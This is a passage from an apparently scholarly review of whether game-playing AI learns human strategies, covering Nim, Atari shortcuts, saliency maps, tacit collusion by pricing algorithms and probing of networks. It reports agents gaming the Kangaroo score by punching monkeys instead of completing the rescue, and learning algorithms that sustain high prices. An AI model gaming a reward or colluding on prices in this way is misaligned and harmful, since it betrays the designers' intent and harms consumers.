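| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | Much better than random |
| The same plus 11 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% | Smaller advantage |
| The same plus 11 and 13 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% | Almost the same as random |

The value network estimates who will win, and Zhou and Riis counted it as correct if its output had the right sign. The argument about the covered heap implies that exactly one in ten of the five-heap positions is lost for the player to move. Zhou and Riis tested the five-heap network on all 3,840 positions, so a network that called every position a win would also have scored 90%. On the seven-heap board, calling every position a win would be right about 94% of the time if all positions were equally likely. The trained network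 scored only 50%, probably because self-play labels each position with the final result for the player to move. Since the players alternate, roughly half of those labels are losses.

So the 90% doesn't show that the five-heap network can recognise a lost position. The policy results are more informative, because choosing moves at random is a fair baseline for them, and by seven heaps the policy network was almost no better than random.

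### Champion and expert mastery

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of skill. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position, and can do so while avoiding positions it doesn't understand. An expert finds the best move in every legal position that can arise.

They illustrate the gap with a board that has one heap of two and a hundred heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the heap of two. Every remaining heap then holds a single counter, so neither player has any real choice left, and a program that has memorised that one move will win every game. An expert must also know what to do when some of the single counters are gone but the heap of two remains. It should take two counters if the number of single heaps is even and one if it is odd, which is the parity problem again. The champion's games from this starting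 position would look exactly like those of a player who knew Bouton's rule.

The five-heap agent shows the same gap one move into the game. In the starting position, its policy network gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, taking the whole heap of nine. But if the opponent goes first and takes two from the heap of seven, the heaps are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The nim-sum is then 11, and the only winning reply is to take seven from the heap of nine. The policy network gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. Search did not correct the error. The reported percentages imply that it visited the winning move once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in more than four million. Self-play seldom leads to this position once the first player has learned to take the heap of nine.

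Search did correct a bad policy on one six-heap position, 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10, where the winning move is to take all ten. The network's four highest-probability moves all lose, but it was less confident in them, and after 65,536 simulations the winning move had just over half of the visits. At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy network spread its probability almost evenly over all the moves. After four million simulations, two of the three winning moves had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. Zhou and Riis list the third as taking seven from the heap of nine, but by Bouton's rule it is taking three from that heap.

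A weakness of the study is that it measures champion strength by a rating against earlier versions of the same agent. A rising rating shows only that the agent beats its ancestors, which is less than the definition requires. The seven-heap agent's rating rose for about 420 rounds of training before it levelled off, although its networks ended up close to guessing. In *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Queen Mary University of London's announcement of the paper's publication in the journal *Machine Learning*, Riis concluded that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

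### Is parity or self-play to blame?

An agent could fail at Nim because networks learn parity badly, or because self-play supplies poor training data. Zhou and Riis ran two controlled experiments on the five-heap board to separate these explanations.

In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position, and left the rest of the training unchanged. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the policy network's. Self-play was therefore producing good enough targets for most positions, but the network was failing to learn them. The value table did about as well as the value network, though, so only the policy comparison supports this conclusion.

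The second experiment changed the rules so that one player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time to make one's own supply last. The same agent learned this within ten rounds of training, which suggests that the code and the board encoding were sound. The result is weaker evidence that parity made ordinary Nim hard to learn. Taking one counter is right in every position, so a network could play well while ignoring most of the board, and many rules unrelated to parity would also be harder to learn.

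Both controls used the smallest board, where the agent did best, so they don't establish what went wrong with seven heaps. The two difficulties may make each other worse there. A player that misjudges a winning position may lose, and self-play then labels that position as lost. In earlier experiments on parity alone, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels could leave a network guessing on strings of moderate length.

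They also offer parallels from Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program built on the AlphaZero method. One is an artificial pawn ending designed to behave like a small game of Nim. The program's policy network gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, but its value network already rated the winning move much higher, and search corrected the choice almost at once. In a second position, from a real game, the program missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining over a million positions. That is a serious blind spot, but it doesn't obviously depend on parity. These examples are only illustrations, since a few chosen positions can't show that parity causes more trouble in chess than other patterns do.

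### Networks that do learn parity

A network can express the winning rule for a Nim board of fixed size, although the "representational bottleneck" to which Zhou and Riis attribute the failure could suggest otherwise. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write every weight of a network for Nim without any training, and the network played its board perfectly. The language model had almost certainly read about Bouton's rule, so this isn't a rediscovery. But it shows that suitable weights exist, so the difficulty is in getting training to find them.

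Networks can learn the nim-sum when training gives them more help. In 2017 John Schulman, a deep learning researcher, replied to Friedman's challenge by training networks directly on the nim-sum of up to ten heaps, each written as five binary digits. Both designs he tried worked. Shipman (2017), in *NIM/Deep Learning*, objected that giving the network binary digits is cheating. The objection has some force, since writing the heaps in binary is half of Bouton's insight, so this input leaks part of the answer. Zhou and Riis's network received rows of counters and had to learn to convert them to binary columns itself.

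Working in steps helps too. The parity of a long string is easy to compute by combining two digits, then combining the result with a third, and so on. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can learn the parity of a hidden subset of digits if it writes down intermediate results. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for learning the parity of a whole string this way, and a much weaker one without the steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes training that starts with the intermediate results written out and gradually replaces them with blanks, so that the network has to compute them internally.

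Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, tested whether a network plays Nim better when given the previous board as well as the current one. The game had 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, and the networks trained on a million examples with all the winning moves marked. A network given only the current board chose a winning move about 8% of the time, even when the heap sizes were written in binary. A network given both boards did so more than 99.9% of the time.

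The second network may well have learned a different rule from Bouton's. If the previous nim-sum was zero, and only then, the player can ignore most of the board and match the opponent's last change. Suppose the heaps are 3, 5, 6, with a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. That changes only the units column, so the player makes the same change elsewhere by reducing the 3 to 2, and the nim-sum is zero again. But if the opponent turns 1, 5, 7 into 1, 4, 7, matching means taking one counter from the first or last heap, while Bouton's rule requires taking two from the last. A position like this would distinguish the two rules, but Riis's test contained none, because every example followed a board with a nim-sum of zero. The one-board network failed, which makes it likely that the second network relied on matching.

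Riis also proves that a restricted class of shallow networks cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. Ordinary trained networks fall outside that class, and Riis cautions that the theorem doesn't settle what they can learn in practice. The evidence shows only that one AlphaZero-style agent, with one kind of network and encoding, did not find Bouton's rule. The networks that learned parity had correct answers or intermediate steps to learn from, which self-play doesn't supply. Zhou and Riis leave open whether newer search methods, or networks that ignore the order of the heaps, would do better. Schulman expected self-play to need a huge number of games but saw no fundamental reason why it should fail.

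## Atari games: tunnelling in Breakout and ball-tracking in Pong

Riis's better Nim network probably matched the opponent's last change instead of computing a nim-sum. Agents trained on video games have taken similar shortcuts. Unlike Nim, these games have no formula for the best move, but a researcher can pause the game, change what is on the screen, and see what the agent does next.

In Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick disappears when the ball hits it, and the player scores points. Skilled players first clear a narrow column at the side of the wall. The ball can then pass through this tunnel and bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, removing many bricks before it comes back down.

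In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained a program called a deep Q-network (DQN) on Atari games, using only the screen images, the score and the available actions. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall and send the ball behind it. Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) called this one of the program's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies".

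A DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

in which r is the reward just received, γ is a number slightly below 1, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Through this formula, the points won behind the wall gradually raise the estimates for the earlier shots that opened the tunnel. A DQN could therefore learn to dig for a delayed payoff, but nothing in the formula requires it to recognise a tunnel.

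### Three explanations for a tunnel

An agent that tunnels in Breakout may be using the human strategy, which is to pick out a partly finished tunnel and place the paddle so that the ball goes there. Or it may only predict more points once a tunnel exists, without being able to steer the ball well enough to make one on purpose. The third possibility is that it returns the ball at a few angles out of habit, so the ball keeps hitting the same part of the wall and eventually breaks through. Training could favour those angles because they lead to tunnels, even though the agent never aims for one during a game.

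Under all three hypotheses, a tunnel appears in ordinary games and the score then jumps, so recordings of these games can't help us distinguish between the hypotheses. A test that could do so needs a tunnel somewhere the agent doesn't usually make one.

### Saliency maps

Before anyone ran that test, researchers tried to answer the question with saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over a game image to show which regions most affect a network's output. One method blurs a small patch of the image, runs the network again, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the screen. Others mask whole objects or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

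People have interpreted these maps in conflicting ways. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used blurring to study a strong Breakout agent and concluded that the agent entered and left a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) took one agent's map as a sign that the agent saw shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy, but speculated that a second agent "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already".

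Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three came with a further experiment. Some saliency methods blur a patch of the screen, which produces an image the game could never show, and the network's output on such an image may mean little. Atrey and colleagues instead edited the game. A mirrored Breakout board is a legitimate position in which a tunnel is just as useful, so an agent that understands tunnels should treat the mirrored tunnel the same way.

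They started with a frame where the tunnel was highly salient. They mirrored the bricks, then mirrored the ball and paddle as well. They also slid the wall sideways in small steps, and repeated this with the ball and paddle moved to the far left. If the agent had learned to identify tunnels, the salience should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right, and the mirrored boards did not produce mirrored saliency maps. The apparent response to the tunnel therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

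The maps also failed in the opposite way, staying almost the same when the behaviour they were supposed to explain changed. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. When Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, the agent played worse, but the saliency of the score hardly changed.

### Moving the tunnel

Saliency doesn't show where the ball goes, so the aiming hypothesis needs a test of behaviour. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) had already run one in *ToyBox*. ToyBox is a rewritten set of Atari games that a researcher can stop, edit and resume, and Atrey and colleagues later used it. The test used two agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. One trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points out of a possible 864, and the other trained for 50 million steps and averaged 777.

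Foley and colleagues took each brick in the wall in turn and removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of completion. They gave the agent one life and up to four minutes of game time, ran 30 trials, and recorded how long the last brick remained. An agent that aims the ball should have finished the tunnel quickly in any column. The less trained of the two agents kept sending the ball to the right side of the screen, and the more trained one kept sending it to the centre column, whatever the board looked like. The median time to remove a brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps.

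| Hypothesis | Saliency when the tunnel moves | Ball when a new column is nearly open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aims for tunnels | Moves with the tunnel | Soon goes to that column |
| Values tunnels | Moves with the tunnel | No firm prediction |
| Habitual angles | Need not move with the tunnel | Goes to the usual places |
| Observed | Depended on location | Went to the usual places |

A second experiment makes it less likely that unfamiliar boards simply confused the agents. Foley and colleagues launched the ball at angles all round the circle, including many that the agents may never have met in training. The agents coped well except with horizontal launches, which can never reach the wall. In *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), the agent in the tunnel test again cleared one central column very quickly and took much longer to clear most of the others.

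For these PPO agents, the evidence favours habit over aiming. The value hypothesis is harder to judge. The mirrored boards are evidence against a general response to tunnels, but a direct test would add a tunnel in each column and check whether the agent's estimate of future reward rises. These experiments did not test the original DQN, so its tunnel remains unexplained, and the human strategy is only one possible explanation.

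### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The first to 21 points wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. Mnih and colleagues wrote that, at a good moment in its play, their agent "starts moving the paddle towards the ball". This suggests an obvious target rule of keeping the paddle level with the ball.

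Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent whose decisions people can read and came across an alternative to the ball-tracking rule. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distances between them, and picks an action with a decision tree. In the Pong state they examined, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position.

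This works because the game's code moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation above 0.99. In ordinary play, staying level with the opponent requires nearly the same movements as staying level with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

To separate the two cues, Delfosse and colleagues altered the game in two ways. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Neither change should hurt a player who watches the ball. In NoEnemy, the readable agent and ordinary deep networks both fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, a kind of saliency map, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the networks appear to use sensible information.

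Pong is still winnable when the opponent is invisible. Delfosse and colleagues also trained a version of the readable agent without any information about the opponent, and it played both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy well. How well an agent plays NoEnemy therefore depends on which cue it learned to use.

### Simplified games, with scores for agents and people

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to many more games. Their collection, HackAtari, alters Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. They focused on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder, and tested agents trained only on the originals. They also recruited people online to practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. The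 final data cover 128 people and 15 games.

The table gives average scores before and after the change. IMPALA is another reinforcement learning system, here with a more complex network than DQN's.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: the cars on the road stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
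| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The people were novices, and in most of these games they scored far below the agents on the original version. What matters is therefore the change in score, which Blüml and colleagues measured against random play:

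change = [(altered − random on altered) − (original − random on original)] / |original − random on original|

Random play in Pong scores −20.6 in both versions. DQN lost 86% of its advantage over random play and IMPALA lost 10%, while people increased theirs by 55%. The human gain in Pong is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap. The pattern is much clearer across all 15 games, where people improved on 13 and even IMPALA lost more than half its advantage on 10.

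The comparison somewhat favours people. They always played the altered version last and had 15 minutes to get used to it, whereas the agents could not learn during the test. The results show that people handle these changes easily with a little practice, but they don't show how well people would do without it.

An agent can also learn to pursue what the score rewards rather than the purpose a person would see in the game. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points than the rescue. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. Without monkeys to punch, such an agent scores almost nothing.

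### Could unfamiliarity explain the failures?

A network that was never trained on an altered game may fail at it for reasons unrelated to its strategy. In *Physical Atari* (2026), for example, agents learned to play through a robotic game controller. When the trained agents switched to a second copy of the same controller, they did worse in all six games, although the games had not changed.

Blüml and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. An agent's score might drop on a harder game only because the agent adapts badly, so they simplified the games and used human scores to check that the changes had not made them harder. This addresses difficulty, but the scores could still have dropped because networks are fragile when an image looks unfamiliar.

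The Breakout results show that this second worry is justified. When all the bricks turned red, PPO still scored 413, against 391 on the original, so a large change to the picture does not always lower the score. When only the paddle and ball turned red, the score fell to 4, probably because the network could no longer find the ball. Such a failure of perception is not evidence about whether the agent was aiming for tunnels.

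LazyEnemy is a much better test of strategy because it leaves every colour and shape unchanged. It only makes the opponent stay still while the ball approaches the agent, which is exactly when the two rules prescribe different moves. The score of a PPO agent that saw the objects with the background removed fell only from 18 to 12 in LazyEnemy, so reinforcement learning can produce an agent that handles this change. Together with the result from the agent trained without the opponent's position, this makes the shortcut the best explanation for the ordinary DQN and PPO results.

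The scores don't distinguish an agent that stays level with a motionless opponent from an agent that moves erratically, since both could lose by 15 points. Recording the heights of the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle would distinguish them, and intervening on the network's internal activity might too. The rival rule may also explain only part of the agent's behaviour, since −15 is better than random play.

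IMPALA's small drop means that an agent can learn Pong without learning the shortcut. IMPALA also scored much lower than DQN in the ordinary game, so a high score there didn't indicate that an agent had learned the human rule.

### Agents in 2026

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers could edit the rules directly. They trained new PPO agents on 15 of these games, and scores again usually fell when the agents played altered versions. The agents found the same shortcuts in the rewritten Kangaroo as in the original, so a quirk of the old software probably did not cause them. These results show that the problem persists under PPO, a standard method from 2017, but they do not show how agents trained with the newest methods would do.

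General-purpose models that take in images and text now play Atari games too. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 games, including Breakout, and paused the game while each model decided what to do. The models often misjudged which way objects were moving. PPO agents trained for a single game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 75% on a set of generated minigames when the game waited for the model, but only 9% in real time.

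AtariBench used the original games, so its scores can't show whether these models rely on shortcuts like the one in Pong. If one of these models dug a tunnel in Breakout, that would also be weaker evidence of rediscovery than the 2015 DQN's tunnel, because the model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of the strategy. The same survey describes a test for such leakage in the card game Slay the Spire. Researchers consistently renamed every term in the game and found that part of the models' performance had come from prior knowledge of it.

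## Pricing algorithms that seem to punish price cuts

The altered Pong and Breakout games let researchers put an agent in chosen situations and watch what it did. Economists have run similar tests on algorithms that set prices. These algorithms often settle on high prices, and when a researcher forces one to cut its price, its rival cuts too, much as a firm in a cartel might.

### Price wars as a way to keep prices high

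Suppose two firms sell similar goods at a high price. Either could win customers by charging slightly less, so the high price is hard to sustain. Firms can sustain it by answering any price cut with a price war, in which both charge low prices for a while before returning to the high price. Cutting the price is unprofitable if the firm that does it loses more in the war than it gained from the cut.

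Economists call this collusion, or tacit collusion if the firms never discuss it. The definition in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) requires a "reward-punishment scheme" that gives firms a reason to keep prices up, so high prices alone don't qualify. Some economists use the term more loosely. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), for example, applies "algorithmic collusion" to any algorithmic prices above the competitive level.

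Customers pay the same whether prices are high because the software optimises badly or because it retaliates against price cuts, but the cause matters for competition law, which mostly targets explicit agreements. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms will soon replace software that merely optimises badly. But if retaliation makes price cuts unprofitable, neither firm has a reason to change anything, and there is no agreement for a court to find. An authority could, however, obtain the software and test it for retaliation.

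The target rule is to charge a high price as long as the rival does, respond to a cut with prices low enough for long enough that the cut loses money, and then return to the high price. In the most important alternative, two algorithms might respond to any disturbance, whether or not it involves cheating, by moving through some low prices and back to where they started. Under both rules, a price war would follow a cut.

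### The simulated market

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two identical firms. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and in each period both firms choose one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. Firm 1 then sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

so its sales fall as its own price p₁ rises and grow as its rival's price p₂ rises. The competitive price is about 1.47. If both firms charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.93.

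Each firm uses Q-learning, the method that DQN adapted for Atari games, but with a table instead of a neural network. The table has a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the firms could have charged in the previous period, and a column for each price that the firm could charge now. Each cell estimates the future profit from that choice. After each period, the algorithm updates only the cell it has just used:

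new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the previous pair of prices, p the price chosen, π the profit earned, and s′ the new pair of prices. In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the weight δ on the next period's profits was 0.95. The algorithms chose prices at random at first and did so less often as training went on. Training ended once neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any row for 100,000 periods, which usually took hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

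The profit measure is

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Over 1,000 runs of the main experiment, Δ averaged 85%.

Calvano and colleagues also trained algorithms that could not have used price wars. Algorithms with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would explain. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, Δ fell to 16%. These results suggest that high profits depend on memory and the weight given to the future, as the human strategy would require. But changing δ also changes how the algorithm learns, and an algorithm could use its memory without using it to deter price cuts.

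### Forcing a price cut

In their main test, Calvano and colleagues forced one of the two trained algorithms to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their tables again.

When both firms' algorithms had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. It did so whether the forced cut was to 1.43 or only to 1.74. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the discounted profits of the firm that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

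After the smallest cuts, both algorithms lowered their prices well below the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if the system were mechanically returning to a resting point. Their argument would be convincing for a system that responds smoothly to disturbances. It is weaker for these algorithms, which look up their prices in a table. Neighbouring rows need not contain similar prices, so a small disturbance can easily cause a large jump.

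*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reproduced the result with 1,024 newly trained pairs. The other algorithm lowered its price in 1,013 of them, and 1,006 returned to their earlier pattern of prices. Pairs of tables filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, though they took almost three times as long. A return to high prices is therefore weak evidence of a learned strategy, because it is only about 1.4 times as likely with trained tables as with random ones.

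### Forcing a price increase

An algorithm that raises its price loses customers to its rival, so the rival has no cheating to punish. If the rival kept its price or raised its own too, its response to price cuts would look like a specific defence against undercutting. If it started a price war anyway, being undercut could not be the trigger.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, tested price increases as a control and found that they also set off price wars. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso got the same result when they forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level. The other algorithm lowered its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, compared with about 1.47 after a forced cut.

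This rules out the simple explanation that the algorithms recognise undercutting and retaliate against it, but it doesn't rule out every reward-punishment scheme. In repeated-game theory, firms may start a price war after any departure from the expected prices, upwards or downwards, and the threat can still deter cuts. Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour is "admissible in equilibrium", although it is unlike the usual accounts of human collusion.

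Human price wars can also start when nobody has cheated. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues trained Q-learning algorithms that could see only the market price, which depended on both firms' output and on random demand. Low prices set off price wars whether the cause was a rival's extra output or weak demand. A standard economic model predicts that rational firms would do the same, because they can't tell the two causes apart. This explanation doesn't apply to the experiment with the forced price increase, because the algorithms there could see exactly what their rival had charged.

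Epivent and Lambin also report that algorithms sometimes settled on outcomes worse for them than ordinary competition, and then penalised departures from those too. This result is even harder to reconcile with the human strategy, because a cartel would have no reason to defend such an outcome.

The structure of the tables explains why price cuts and increases have such similar effects. With learning switched off, each pair of past prices leads to exactly one new pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced all 225 starting price pairs and found that, for 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of algorithms, all 225 led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so prices would recover after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same thing in 92% of their runs, but they took it as a sign that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation.

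### A price war that deters only one firm

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) showed that the pattern after a forced cut can appear even when one firm could undercut the other without being punished. In its example, firms can charge only the competitive price (low) or the monopoly price (high). Each firm charges the low price only if firm 1 charged low and firm 2 charged high in the previous period.

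| Period | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 1's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | High | High | 0.3375 |
| 1 | Low (forced) | High | 0.3679 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 0.2229 |
| 3 | High | High | 0.3375 |

Firm 1 gains 0.03 from the cut and loses 0.11 in the next period, so the cut appears to be punished. But if firm 2 charged the low price in every period, firm 1 would keep charging the high price, because its own last price would always have been high. Firm 2 would then earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375. High prices persist only because firm 2 never tries this. Forcing firm 2 to cut its price would have revealed the problem, because firm 1 would not have reacted.

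With only two prices, den Boer and colleagues could list all 256 pairs of strategies and check which were equilibria, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its strategy. Two of the three equilibria punish price cuts. Under grim trigger, a firm charges the low price forever after any cut. Under win-stay lose-shift, a firm charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. Of 1,000 simulated runs, 41% ended with both firms playing win-stay lose-shift and 2.4% with both playing grim trigger. About 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a good part of the high pricing occurred outside any equilibrium.

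Den Boer and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages may not carry over to a market with 15 prices. The two-price market also can't include the price-increase control, because it has no price above the high one.

Their objection to the profit measure applies to any number of prices. Two firms that always charged the monopoly price, whatever the other did, would have a Δ of 100% without any punishment. Firms choosing at random from the 15 prices would reach about 50%, because 13 of those prices are above the competitive one. Den Boer and colleagues add that, with δ at 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of the total the algorithm is supposed to maximise, while learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods. That is a good reason to doubt that a firm would choose this algorithm, but it isn't evidence of which strategy the trained algorithm follows.

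A low price after a cut may not be a response to the rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) found that algorithms can learn schemes that keep prices high through "self-punishment", independently of the rival's actions. An authority that checked only whether the software used competitors' past prices would miss these schemes.

### Longer deviations and new partners

If an algorithm uses price wars to deter cheating, no form of cheating by its rival should be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that the usual one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of their pairs. They then froze each algorithm's table and calculated the most profitable long-run plan against it. Such a plan, which can include repeated cuts and account for the other algorithm's reactions, raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average. Both algorithms were already using the most profitable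 plan against each other in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

This conflicts with the original results. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their runs ended in an equilibrium, that the average loss from not playing the best response was 0.2%, and that there was little to gain by exploiting the trained algorithms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered changing one price at a time, starting from the prices the algorithms normally charged, and so missed longer plans. Differences in training may also explain part of the conflict. When they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell but was still 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to give a precise figure.

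Pairing a trained algorithm with an unfamiliar one tests whether its strategy works with algorithms other than its training partner. Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners and saw Δ drop from 85% to about 20%, then recover as the new partners kept learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off and found that a similar index, based on prices, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 and stayed there.

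Human firms used to different prices might also clash with a new competitor, so the drop alone doesn't show that the algorithms lack the human strategy. But re-matched algorithms whose original pairs had settled on the same price did just as badly, with an index of 0.14. They shared a price but could no longer return to it from other starting points.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired the algorithms with a program that charged a high price until its partner undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the algorithms had undercut it. The program's high price may have been unfamiliar to some of them, which could partly explain this result. The algorithms' tables are large enough to hold a punishment rule, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand into a table of the same size. The algorithms probably failed to learn such a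 rule because they try fewer random prices as training goes on, and so get little experience of what happens after unusual prices.

### Other pricing agents

Q-learning can find a recognisable punishment rule in some markets, despite the evidence against punishment in the 15-price market. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned to respond to a deviation by charging the competitive price for one period, which made cooperating with it more profitable than cheating. In the simplified market of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful algorithms learned win-stay lose-shift.

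Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer, faster-learning method to train neural-network agents that could choose any price. The agents could reach high prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable, and Frick concludes that high prices were then mutual best responses. In the rest, an agent could typically gain only hundredths of a percent by deviating, far less than the 17.5% for Q-learning. Forcing these agents to raise their prices would show whether the punishments are specific to undercutting.

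*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. Because of possible leakage from training data, a price war between such agents would be weaker evidence of rediscovery, as would a language model's tunnel in Breakout. The forced price increase would still be a useful control, since an agent applying what it had read about cartels should not start a price war when a rival raises its price.

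## Chess, Hex and Sokoban: human concepts inside game-playing networks

Researchers could read a pricing algorithm's whole strategy from its table, but a chess network's strategy is spread over millions of numbers. They can use probes and interventions to check, less directly, whether the network contains a particular human concept and uses it.

### Probes and interventions in a two-unit network

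Suppose a tiny network has to say which side has more pawns on a chessboard. It receives the number of white pawns, x, and the number of black pawns, y, and has two internal units:

u = x − y

v = x + y

The network outputs "White" when u is positive, whatever the value of v. With six white pawns and four black ones, u is 2 and v is 10, so the network outputs "White".

A researcher who knows none of this could train a probe to predict the total number of pawns from the two units. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each unit by a weight and add up the results. Training would give u a weight of 0 and v a weight of 1, and the probe would be right about every position. The total is present in the network, but it has no effect on the answer. The researcher could discover this by intervening on each unit. If v is changed from 10 to 3, the answer is still "White", but changing u from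 2 to −2 makes it "Black".

A probe can also compute things that the network doesn't. Neither unit holds the number of white pawns, but a probe can get it from (u + v)/2. A complicated enough probe might compute almost any concept itself, so researchers keep probes simple and train comparison probes on the raw board or on a network with random weights. If these do just as well, training the network has not made the concept any easier to read.

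Interventions can also mislead by creating impossible inputs or internal states. Setting v to 3 while u stays at 2 corresponds to a board with two and a half white pawns, which cannot exist, like the blurred screens in the Atari studies. Activation patching reduces this risk by copying activity recorded from one real position into the network while it processes another.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

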